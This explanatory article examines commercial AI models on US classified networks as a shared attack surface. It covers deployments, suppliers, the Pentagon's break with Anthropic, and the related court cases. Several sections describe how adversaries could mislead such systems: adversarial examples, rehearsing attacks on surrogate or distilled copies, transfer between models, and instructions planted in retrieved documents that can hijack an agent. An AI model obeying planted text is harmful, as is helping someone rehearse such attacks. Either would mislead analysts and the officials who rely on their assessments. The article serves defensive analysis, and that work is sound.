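# Commercial AI models in intelligence agencies as a shared attack surface

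## What a shared attack surface is

In computer security, a system's attack surface is all the points at which an adversary can influence it. For an office network, these include passwords, email attachments and unpatched programs, while for an AI model they are mainly the text and images people give it. US intelligence and defence agencies now run commercial AI models on classified networks, and they buy satellite imagery and translation tools from outside vendors. Vendors also sell the same systems, or closely related ones, to the public, so an adversary can privately study something close to what an agency uses.

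Most of the newer products are built on foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that the developer or others then adapt to many tasks. Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, is a foundation model that can translate, summarise and write code. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey by Bommasani and colleagues. The most capable foundation models of their time are also called frontier models. Some developers sell access to a model but keep private its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Others publish the parameters, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can download Meta's Llama, for example, and run it on their own machines. Fine-tuning makes a new model by training an existing one further for a narrower purpose, such as recognising warships. Distillation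 makes a new model by training it on the outputs of another, so that a small model picks up some of the abilities of a large one.

### An example pipeline

In this invented example, an analyst monitors a foreign naval port. The later steps of the example match the arrangement that *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes at US agencies.

Every morning the agency receives local social network posts by dockworkers and their families in their own language, pictures of the harbour from a satellite company, articles from the regional press, and reports from diplomats and informants. A translation model turns the posts into English. A detection model draws a box around each ship in the pictures and labels its type. Software then files the translations, the ship counts and the reports in a document library on the classified network.

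The analyst asks the system whether there are more landing ships in port than last week. The system searches the library for relevant passages and sends them to a commercial language model on secure servers, which writes a one-page answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The analyst reads the page, perhaps opens two or three of the source documents, and writes an assessment. The person who receives the assessment won't open any of those documents.

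German explains that the library in such a system holds only documents the analyst is cleared to read, and that the software often erases questions and answers at the end of a session to keep secrets out of the model's later training. These safeguards help prevent leaks but do little to protect the system from the information that enters it.

An outsider can influence the pipeline at several points without breaking into anything. Anyone with an account can write a post. Whoever runs the port can't touch the satellite, but decides what lies on the quay and what the decks look like from above. A foreign ministry can place an article or get a document to someone likely to pass it on. None of them can reach the analyst's question, the model's parameters or the servers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute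 NIST, uses the term "resource control" for an attacker's power over outside material that a model consumes while it is in use. It notes that language models take in data and instructions through the same channel, so a sentence inside a document can act as a command. Researchers have used such planted text to make systems produce wrong summaries or leave out certain sources.

Errors also pass from one model to the next. If the translation model drops a "not", the library holds a false English sentence, and even a flawless summary will repeat it. All-source intelligence offers some protection. CNSS (2015), the US government's Committee on National Security Systems, defines it as work that draws on every kind of source, from informants to imagery and intercepted signals. A picture of a full harbour, for example, will contradict a false post saying it is empty. That protection weakens if the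 same adversary can mislead the detection model too. Officials expect more deception. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports that a US Special Operations leader warned in August 2026 that AI-enabled deception threatens future operations.

Classified networks sit behind an air gap. CNSS strictly defines an air gap as an interface where two systems have no physical connection and data crosses only by hand, under human control, as when a technician carries satellite pictures across on a disk. In everyday use, an air-gapped network is one cut off from the public internet, physically or logically. Either way, the gap stops outsiders from logging in or sending the model questions. The posts and pictures still cross it because the system is meant to read them.

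### Practising on a stand-in

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model misread it. In the classic case, the right stickers on a stop sign cause an image classifier to label it a speed limit sign, even though a driver still sees a stop sign. At the invented port, a pattern on a deck might lead the detection model to label a landing ship as a barge.

Such alterations can be crude. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial product that detects phishing pages, fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had flagged as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. The count excludes pages that fooled the detector outright, because such pages would not have been flagged.

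Crude tricks take trial and error, so an adversary needs a model to test them on. A surrogate model is one the adversary can study freely in place of the one it wants to mislead. For example, an open-weight model on a rented server could stand in for the agency's summariser. Transfer occurs when an input made to mislead one model also misleads another, as when a deck pattern designed against a downloaded detector also defeats the agency's. Researchers have used this method against a commercial product, the email filter sold by the security company Proofpoint. They trained an imitation of the filter, studied it, and used what they learned to get past the real one.

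Vassilev and colleagues draw the same connection for language models. Some misleading inputs work on many models, so attackers can practice on open-weight models before targeting closed ones. These inputs are mostly strings that get a chatbot to answer requests it should refuse, and the finding may not extend to inputs that make a model summarize a shipping report falsely.

If a closely related version of the agency's model is available to the public, an adversary may not need a substitute from another model family. Attacks that rely only on sending inputs and reading the answers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to defeat a classifier. A customer of the public service can send thousands of queries to that version, even though outsiders can't query the agency's own model behind an air gap.

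### What "shared" can mean

The phrase "shared attack surface" covers three situations that are easy to run together.

Several agencies may use the same model. The software platform Ask Sage, through which officials query commercial models, had 14,000 subscribing teams across 27 US government agencies in the spring of 2026, according to German. It offers more than one model, so agencies that share the platform do not necessarily share a weakness. Officials had less choice on the Pentagon's classified networks, where Claude was one of the few language models approved until Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out early in 2026. Defense One (2026) reported that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in May that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". By then it had made deals with eight developers. If two agencies run the same model over the same planted post, they will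 make the same mistake, and a reader who sees both reports will take their agreement as independent confirmation.

Different models may share components or training data. According to *Foundation models in brief* (2022), AI can become uniform because new models may be adjusted versions of a few foundation models, their training data may come from a few datasets, and a few organisations may build them. Many multimodal models, which take images as well as text, also reuse an existing image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers the rest of the model can process. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* compares a flaw in a foundation model to a faulty part that a manufacturer has supplied for many cars or aircraft. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) attributes this reuse to the high cost of the models, which pay for themselves only if people use them repeatedly.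 In its experiments, sharing training data already appeared to make different systems fail the same people more often.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is a less visible link between models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and that volunteers have trained open models from five developers on outputs attributed to Claude. An agency that buys a translation tool from one company and a summarisation tool from another may therefore get the same weakness in both, and its purchase records wouldn't show this.

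Finally, the adversary may have the same model as the agency. It can take out a subscription or download the parameters. It can also try to copy a closed model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of large-scale Chinese efforts to do this in September 2026. The agencies were concerned about theft, but a model distilled from Claude would presumably also be a better surrogate for developing attacks on Claude than an unrelated model would.

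These situations can occur separately and need different remedies. If the government built its own model and gave it to every agency, they would all depend on one system, but outsiders could not practise attacking it. If a single agency uses a model that anyone can download, any adversary can get a copy, but other agencies are not necessarily affected. Adding vendors helps when every agency depends on one model, but it helps less if the vendors' models have a common ancestry, and it does not take any model off public sale.

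### The Microsoft precedent

The worry is older than foundation models. A field planted with a single variety of one crop is a monoculture, and one blight can destroy all of it. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report for an American computer industry association, applied this idea to Microsoft, whose Windows system ran on most of the world's desktop computers. Identical software has identical flaws, so an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, will work on every machine that has the flaw. The report therefore treated Microsoft's dominance as a matter of national security. By extension, a model monoculture exists when many users depend on one model, or on models similar enough to fail together. For example, every agency's translation model might drop the same "not".

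Two years later, Geer quantified part of the argument in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*. If each of *y* employees has a probability *x* of bringing in an infection, the probability that none does is (1 − *x*)^*y*, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*. In a firm of 5,000 people, this reaches one half when *x* is only about 1 in 7,200. In a firm of 100,000, it does so when *x* is about 1 in 144,000. Geer then assumed that one infection inside the firm spreads to the other machines, which it can do because they are the same.

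Geer also gave the opposing case, that an organisation can manage its risks consistently when everything is alike. This argument has force for AI because an agency with one model can test it far more thoroughly than it could test eight. Buyers mostly chose uniformity. Members of Congress questioned the chief information officer of the Department of Homeland Security about monoculture within days of the 2003 report, but the department still ended up with more than 200,000 desktops, all Microsoft. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Microsoft announced in March 2006 that it would scramble code in Windows Vista to make it more resistant to viruses and worms. This offered some diversity while everyone kept buying from the same company.

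The analogy with AI models is weak in places. An exploit can give an attacker control of a computer, including its files and its connections to other computers. An adversarial example usually causes one wrong answer about one input, without damaging the model. The error also doesn't spread by itself. Geer's arithmetic depends on an infection that spreads from machine to machine, whereas a painted deck misleads only the models that process images of that deck, although people may copy the false count from one report into another. The attacker can't see whether the attack worked, because the output stays on the classified network, and an analyst who knows the port may not believe the summary.

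In other respects the comparison understates the risk from AI. A software company can usually patch a flaw once somebody finds it, but Vassilev and colleagues report that many proposed defences against adversarial examples have failed against stronger attacks, and that the more promising ones tend to reduce accuracy or require a lot of computation. A misled model is also more like a compromised computer if it can act. Planted text can hijack an AI agent, a program that takes steps on its own towards a goal, and make it carry out the attacker's task. An agent with access to a document library is therefore much closer than a summariser to the computers Geer had in mind.

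One part of the 2003 argument carries over almost unchanged to AI models. An attacker could buy a copy of Windows, practise on it at home for as long as necessary, and approach the real target only when the exploit worked. This worked because the copy in a shop was, for the attacker's purposes, the same as the copy in a ministry. Commercial AI models may also give an adversary something to rehearse on, but an agency may run a different version from the one on sale, with other instructions and its own fine-tuning, on a network that other customers never see.

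## How a commercial language model is installed on a classified network

A trained language model is a set of files that hold its parameters, or weights, and a program that runs them. Anyone with the files can copy them exactly, so a vendor can put the same model on a server for paying customers and on a server inside a secret network, and an agency doesn't have to build its own model. Preparing the system that will run the copy takes longer than copying the files. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that Microsoft spent 18 months on its first isolated system and overhauled a supercomputer in Iowa for it.

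### From the vendor's computers to the analyst's screen

The vendor trains the model on its own machines, normally without classified data. Training determines how the model responds to a given sentence or picture, including which inputs it will misread. This stage doesn't take place on an isolated network, because the vendor is making a product for general use. Some vendors also offer a government version that behaves somewhat differently.

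Agencies have a good reason to keep their secrets out of a model's training data. German illustrates it with an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured. An analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from agents in Asia. If engineers had trained a model on all of the agency's files, that analyst could ask it for the agents' real names and might get them. Even so, the Pentagon has reportedly discussed training models on secret data, which drew immediate criticism. With retrieval-augmented generation, the model only looks secrets up, so its parameters can stay as the vendor made them.

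The weights then go into a government cloud, a group of data centres where a company such as Microsoft or Amazon runs many of its commercial services on a network that only the government can reach. The government has to accredit the service before officials put secrets into it. For secret military data, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, checks the service against a standard called Impact Level 6 (IL6). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7, the next level up, a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Intelligence agencies apply their own rulebook, Intelligence Community Directive 503.

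Approval used to take so long that products were out of date when they arrived. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), CIA director Ratcliffe said that the agency had needed up to 24 months to buy new technology, and then at least nine more to assess its security. It now aims to complete most purchases within six months. Faster approval gives analysts better tools. It also makes the vendor more likely to still be selling the same model to the public when the agency starts using it.

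Impact levels are standards for storing and processing data safely. A service can meet them and still run a model that misreads a doctored document, because an exact copy of the weights has the same weaknesses as the original. Finding those weaknesses requires separate tests. The Pentagon can run them before deployment, as Anthropic argued in a court filing described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

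Anthropic also told the court that it has no view of Claude and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed it. Newsday reported the related statement that Anthropic can't manipulate Claude on classified military networks. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. But the claim is consistent with what Microsoft said two years earlier about its own isolated model. That model was static, meaning it could read files but did not learn from them or from the internet.

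OpenAI describes a closer connection to its product. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the Pentagon's other name), the company says it runs a "safety stack" around its models on the classified cloud. It says it can update the stack's classifiers, the programs that flag forbidden uses. If the network is fully cut off, OpenAI could hardly do this from its ordinary offices. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reported that OpenAI was sending engineers to work with the Pentagon, and engineers with access to the network could make the updates from inside.

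The public service and a sealed network would differ most when someone discovers a new way to mislead the model. The vendor can see people trying the trick on the public service and adjust the model or its filters. The model on a sealed network stays vulnerable until someone brings in a correction, and the vendor can't tell whether an adversary has already used the weakness there.

Installing a model on an accredited server does not give it access to this week's reports. An integrator, a company that combines other companies' products into one working system, has to connect it to the agency's files. Much of this work is clerical. The company Unstructured, for example, converts handwritten notes and unusual classified file formats into searchable text. The system then stores the text in a vector database, which represents each passage as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings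 have similar numbers. An analyst who asks about warships can then find a report that mentions only frigates. Another company, Arize AI, sells software that checks the finished system for errors.

The documents, the index and the analysts' questions stay on the classified network, but the software that handles them is often commercial. German found that Unstructured and Arize both serve a fairly even mix of government and commercial clients. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) lists the company's document search product, which businesses can also buy, among the services available on its secret and top-secret clouds. An adversary may therefore be able to study how an agency's system finds documents as well as how its model processes them.

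Most analysts reach the model through an analytic platform, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to combine imagery, sensor data and reports. The platform checks which documents the user may see, adds its own instructions to the question and sends everything to the model. Outsiders probably know less about these instructions and permissions than about any other part of the system. Because the platform stands between the user and the model, an agency can replace the model and keep the rest of the system. The Pentagon did this on Maven in 2026, after its break with Anthropic.

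### What the air gap stops

An air gap keeps outsiders away from the model and also protects the secrets it processes, since an analyst can't send a classified report to the vendor by pasting it into a chat window. William Chappell, who led the GPT-4 project at Microsoft, said in DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) that anyone connected to the internet is always defending against people "probing and trying to wreak havoc".

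Foreign material still crosses the gap, as the posts and harbour pictures did in the port example. According to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, the National Security Agency takes in intercepted foreign communications every day, along with signals from radar and weapons systems. The people who write those messages and operate those radars partly control what the NSA receives. If they suspect someone is listening, they can send a false message, and the agency's collection system will carry it across the gap.

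Scanning incoming files for malicious code will catch many viruses. The same scan would not normally flag a photograph of a painted deck or a letter with a false date, because nothing is wrong with the files themselves. Planted instructions to a language model fall between these cases. A filter can look for them, but they consist of ordinary sentences and may resemble the rest of the document.

Erasing an analyst's session doesn't remove a false document from the library, so the search may find it for another analyst months later. The document can't alter a static model's parameters, so once somebody deletes it, it can affect new answers only through reports that have already repeated it.

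An agency's exposure depends on what its staff use the model for. Tidying in-house code or shortening a leave policy gives a foreign government little opportunity to interfere. But when an officer asks what a foreign navy did last week, the answer relies on material that the navy could have influenced. The air gap offers the least protection for this kind of work, and the NSA wants AI largely because it has more foreign material than its people can read.

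### Deployments since 2024

Microsoft's GPT-4 service went live on 2 May 2024, in a cloud built for top-secret data. Manson reported that it was the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet, and that about 10,000 people could in theory use it. Chappell said that it was already answering questions, although the intelligence agencies had not yet tested and accredited it. Microsoft said that the authorisation for top-secret work came early in 2025, at least eight months after the service went live. DISA approved the service for IL6 in February of that year.

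In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's platform, which ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS) in an IL6-accredited environment. Businesses were using the same two model families at the time. Palantir also became an early user of Microsoft's OpenAI service on the secret and top-secret clouds, so by the spring of 2025 it could use models from two developers.

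Officials appear to have used one of the two much more than the other. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the developer of Grok. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, Anthropic was the only early partner for the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform whose models were also part of classified work. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's authorisations unless the Pentagon made little use of the approved OpenAI service or DefenseScoop left out models that came through Microsoft.

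Vendors began to make products for this market. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models only for national security customers, and said that agencies were already using them. Google started to sell a version of Gemini that customers can run on air-gapped servers in their own buildings. In April 2026 the Pentagon arranged to use Gemini for classified tasks, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). OpenAI had made its own agreement in February, and Engadget noted that its models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses at the time.

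On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI at both IL6 and IL7. The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. An earlier version that morning listed seven companies, and Oracle joined a few hours later. Not all eight are meant to supply a language model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described a mixture of open models, proprietary models and infrastructure companies.

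A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were on contract while others were still settling the details, so the agreements did not mean that eight new systems were running. The Pentagon gave no dates, and DefenseScoop could not establish which companies already had authorisation to deploy on classified networks. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had deployed tools from OpenAI and SpaceX before the announcement.

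Firmer evidence came in September, when Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the military's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The work on Maven had moved months earlier. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He was defending the Pentagon's decision to drop Claude, so the comparison of quality deserves some caution, but his remarks are good evidence that people were using both replacements.

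The table gives the most advanced stage that public accounts support for each of the eight.

| Company | What it mainly supplies | Stage reached on classified networks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The models behind ChatGPT | In use on Maven by September 2026 | Vincent |
| SpaceX | Grok | In use on Maven by September 2026 | Vincent |
| Microsoft | Cloud, and access to OpenAI's models | Authorised for secret and top-secret data since early 2025 | Microsoft |
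| AWS | Cloud | Hosted Claude at IL6 from November 2024 | Anthropic and Palantir |
| Google | Gemini | Chosen for classified tasks in April 2026 | WinBuzzer |
| Nvidia | Chips and open-weight models | Agreement of May 2026 | Breaking Defense |
| Reflection | Open-weight models | Agreement of May 2026 | Breaking Defense |
| Oracle | Cloud | Agreement of May 2026 | Breaking Defense |

The companies in the lower rows may have got further than the table shows, because neither they nor the Pentagon have to announce when a classified system goes into use. The table also leaves out agencies that choose their own models. Breaking Defense reported in May that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the administration's attempt to ban the company from government work. Mythos was not yet on public sale, so an adversary could not have practised attacks on the same model at that time.

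### GenAI.mil

Most of the Pentagon's published figures about language models concern GenAI.mil, a website where military and civilian staff can use commercial models for unclassified work. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025. It is cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive information below the secret level, such as personnel or contracting files. German reported in April 2026 that GenAI.mil could not search outside databases of top-secret files, unlike products from Palantir or Ask Sage.

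Google's Gemini was the only model on GenAI.mil for almost nine months. In June, Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* that ChatGPT would be next, but it did not arrive until 31 August. The Pentagon added Grok the same day, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The three products are called Gemini for Government, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article by Lopez for the Pentagon's news service, suggests that staff can now get "a first, second and third opinion". Those opinions are useful as a check only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

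The number of users grew from 1.3 million at the start of May to almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The most recent figure is still 1.7 million, out of a workforce of about 3 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). The count published in May included everyone who had ever used the site, so it gives little indication of how often they returned. By then, 1.3 million people had written "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. If that means between 20 and 99 million, the average user had written between 15 and 76 prompts, or at most about four a week.

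Some staff use it far more than that. One official told Vincent that they refused to look at any work their team had not run through AI at least once. Another complained that a job that took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription took four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil could not access the official's email or let them build agents. The Pentagon counts hundreds of thousands of agents on the site, so it and the official may mean different things by the word. A chatbot with saved instructions for filling in travel forms is an agent in a loose sense, but it can't open an inbox and act on the emails in it.

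GenAI.mil matters to the security of classified systems mainly indirectly. Staff use it for planning, policy and logistics documents, and analysts on classified networks may later draw on some of these, so an error in an unclassified document can reach classified work. The figure of 1.7 million GenAI.mil users does not measure how many people use AI on secret data, and the Pentagon has not published a comparable figure for its classified networks.

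### What the intelligence agencies use the models for

The CIA introduced a service similar to ChatGPT for unclassified work in 2023, and officials soon wanted one for classified work. Manson quotes Sheetal Patel, then an assistant director of the agency, telling a conference in 2024 that there was a race to use generative AI on intelligence data and that the first country to do so would win.

In a speech on 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* adds that the projects covered tasks such as data processing and translation. Over the coming years, the CIA plans to put AI "coworkers" into the platforms its analysts use. These would draft key judgments, edit text for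 clarity and check drafts against the agency's standards for analysis. They would also sort incoming material and point out trends for analysts to examine. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

The effect of an error depends on the task. If the model edits a paragraph badly, the analyst who wrote it will probably notice. If the model sorts a thousand intercepted messages and puts the important one at the bottom, the analyst may never see that message or notice the mistake. Drafting key judgments is also sensitive, because those are the sentences busy officials are most likely to read.

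Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much people contributed. Defense One reported only that AI had generated it, while Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described a report with no human involvement and The Decoder called it fully autonomous. Defense One's account doesn't identify the report's subject or the model that wrote it. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the report drew on foreign sources that an adversary could have influenced or summarised something routine. The Decoder also reported Ellis's assurance that humans will keep making the important decisions.

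CIA director Ratcliffe said in the June speech that the agency would take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct" and could not wait for an approach without risk. The agency can correct course only if it finds out that something has gone wrong. Users will report a program that crashes, but they will see no sign of a problem in a fluent summary of a false document.

The NSA wants to use AI mainly to process more material. David Imbordino, who heads its cybersecurity directorate, told a conference in Washington that the agency was looking at how AI could help it "triage so much more". Analysts would use it to compare scattered pieces of information and find anomalies, which now takes days or weeks. The NSA has the longest experience with automated analysis and is perhaps also the most exposed, since so much of what it reads comes directly from foreign governments and armed forces.

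The agency doesn't intend to settle on one supplier. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "we want access to all models", according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. The NSA is also helping to carry out an executive order of June 2026, under which developers can voluntarily give the government certain models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order calls for classified tests of how well a model can hack, but those tests won't necessarily show how easily a planted document can mislead it.

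Kosiba has also said that people will always have to "double-, triple-check" what the models produce, ExecutiveGov reported. The immediate concern was compliance with the law, but the same checks could catch a planted falsehood if the person checking goes back to the original intercept and compares it with other sources. Doing this for every answer would use up much of the time the model saves, so somebody has to choose which answers to check. An adversary would want its false message to produce an answer that looks too ordinary to be chosen.

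## How many suppliers the agencies depend on

An analyst's question on a classified network passes through several companies' products. One company trained the model, another may own the servers it runs on, and a third wrote the software that finds the documents and displays the result. An agency with four models on one company's platform still depends on that company. Counting models can therefore overstate an agency's choice of suppliers, as can counting agreements, such as the eight the Pentagon made in May 2026.

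### Models, clouds, integrators and platforms

Much of the public detail concerns Palantir's Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies Palantir as the system's prime software integrator. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, lists the models that Palantir's chief technology officer said the Pentagon was using in October 2026. They were models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose Grok model the Pentagon obtains through SpaceX, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

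The table combines these accounts with the deployments described earlier. It covers US military and intelligence users.

| Layer | What it supplies | Known suppliers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The trained model | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Nvidia; Anthropic at the Pentagon until autumn 2026 | Stan |
| Cloud host | Accredited servers | Microsoft, AWS, Oracle; Google for air-gapped servers | Breaking Defense, Microsoft |
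| Integrator | Links between the model, the documents and the users | Palantir; Unstructured and Arize AI for parts of the work | CSIS, German |
| Platform | The software in which analysts ask and read | Maven, Ask Sage; GenAI.mil for unclassified work | CSIS, German |

Several companies do more than one of these jobs. Google trains Gemini and sells the servers to run it on. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models and sells the search software that picks documents for them. Palantir is the integrator on Maven and owns the platform, where it once ran Claude on Amazon's cloud. A buyer who changed the model on Maven would still be paying Palantir, and perhaps Amazon.

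Sharing a cloud and sharing a platform create different risks. An outage stops both models on a shared cloud, but the servers don't affect how either model interprets a sentence. A platform affects the models' answers because it selects the passages they receive and adds its own instructions. If three models rely on one search tool, they all receive any false document it returns, and none receives a true one it ranks too low.

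An agency that can choose among several models still depends on a single supplier if they all run on one platform. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing any given supplier, and that the losses are independent. With one model on one platform, the chance of losing the service is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. With three interchangeable models, the chance of losing all three is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent, so the overall risk falls to about 10 per cent, nearly all of it from the platform. A fourth model would barely change that figure, but a second platform would reduce it to about 1 per cent.

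The number of suppliers matters less if one of them handles most of the work. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share and adding the squares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the effective number of suppliers. Three suppliers with equal shares count as three. If one supplier handles 80 per cent of the work and two others handle 10 per cent each, the sum is 0.66 and the effective number is about 1.5.

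### The break with Anthropic

CSIS found that Claude had powered all of Maven's language-model features up to the start of 2026, so the platform had a single supplier for them. Palantir's commercial customers could choose from a catalogue of models, but few of those were available on classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that Claude had until recently been the only large language model publicly known to operate on those networks, although Microsoft was authorised to offer OpenAI's models there.

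The arrangement ended because the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could force other government contractors to drop Claude too (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). The government usually reserves that label for foreign companies.

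The episode shows what happens when a large organisation has to remove its main AI supplier. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, expected the work around the swap to be slow, and said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needed security approval.

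Both were partly right. The work on Maven moved early, but by Emil Michael's count the whole migration was only about 90 per cent complete on 10 September. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean article relaying a BBC report of 5 October, wrote that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. It had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was built into several systems. Sankar told CBS on 11 October that the replacement was complete. According to these accounts, the migration was over before December 2026, roughly seven months after the formal designation.

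That is quick compared with the years the CIA used to take to buy and approve new technology. The Pentagon had a head start because it had already signed contracts with rival developers in 2025 and Palantir had built its software to work with different models. An agency that had connected Claude directly to its own files would probably have taken longer.

The Pentagon also had to overcome its own users' preferences. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* noted that officials across the government widely considered Anthropic's tools better than its competitors', and that military users were slow to give them up. An agency that has authorised several suppliers can therefore still depend heavily on one because its users prefer that supplier's product.

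Sankar said that the change had no operational impact. Palantir gains if customers believe they can change models without trouble, and Sankar credited this ability with driving the company's commercial growth. Kahn had predicted a less visible problem. People who work with a model for months learn which of its answers to double-check, and after a change they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. The errors they miss could do harm without stopping any operation. To detect this, the Pentagon would have to compare how many errors analysts missed before and after the change, and neither Sankar nor Michael offered such a figure.

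Michael did concede that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the original arrangement was a mistake because "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model". According to Vincent, Michael's reason was that the model might have fallen behind its competitors and left troops with an inferior tool. In May, Michael had promised that the department would never again depend on one model and called the eight new agreements a "counterstatement" to the conflict with Anthropic, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026).

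How far the Pentagon has diversified depends on how much it uses each replacement model. When 90 per cent of the work had moved, the effective number of model suppliers could have been anywhere from 1.2, if one new model took over all of that work, to 4.7, if four shared it equally. Sankar said that the people who build applications on the platform choose the model. If most of them choose the same one, the Pentagon could end up relying on its supplier about as heavily as it relied on the previous one.

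Michael's reason for wanting several suppliers also affects how the Pentagon is likely to use them. It only needs a spare model to switch to if its current one falls behind, but to catch a planted falsehood it would have to give the same document to two models and compare their answers, which costs more.

### The court cases

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under a law that protects the defence industry's suppliers. Lin also cancelled Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order that military contractors boycott Anthropic.

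On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a general federal purchasing law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk.

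On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The full court had not yet decided whether to grant it by 20 November, when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Morse thought the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling was still in force. A final victory for Anthropic would lift the ban but wouldn't oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude again.

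The judges were considering whether the Pentagon could rely on Anthropic, not whether a foreign government could mislead its model. Models from the companies that replaced Anthropic might also be misled. Removing a supplier from a network through a supply chain designation does not necessarily make the remaining models harder to deceive.

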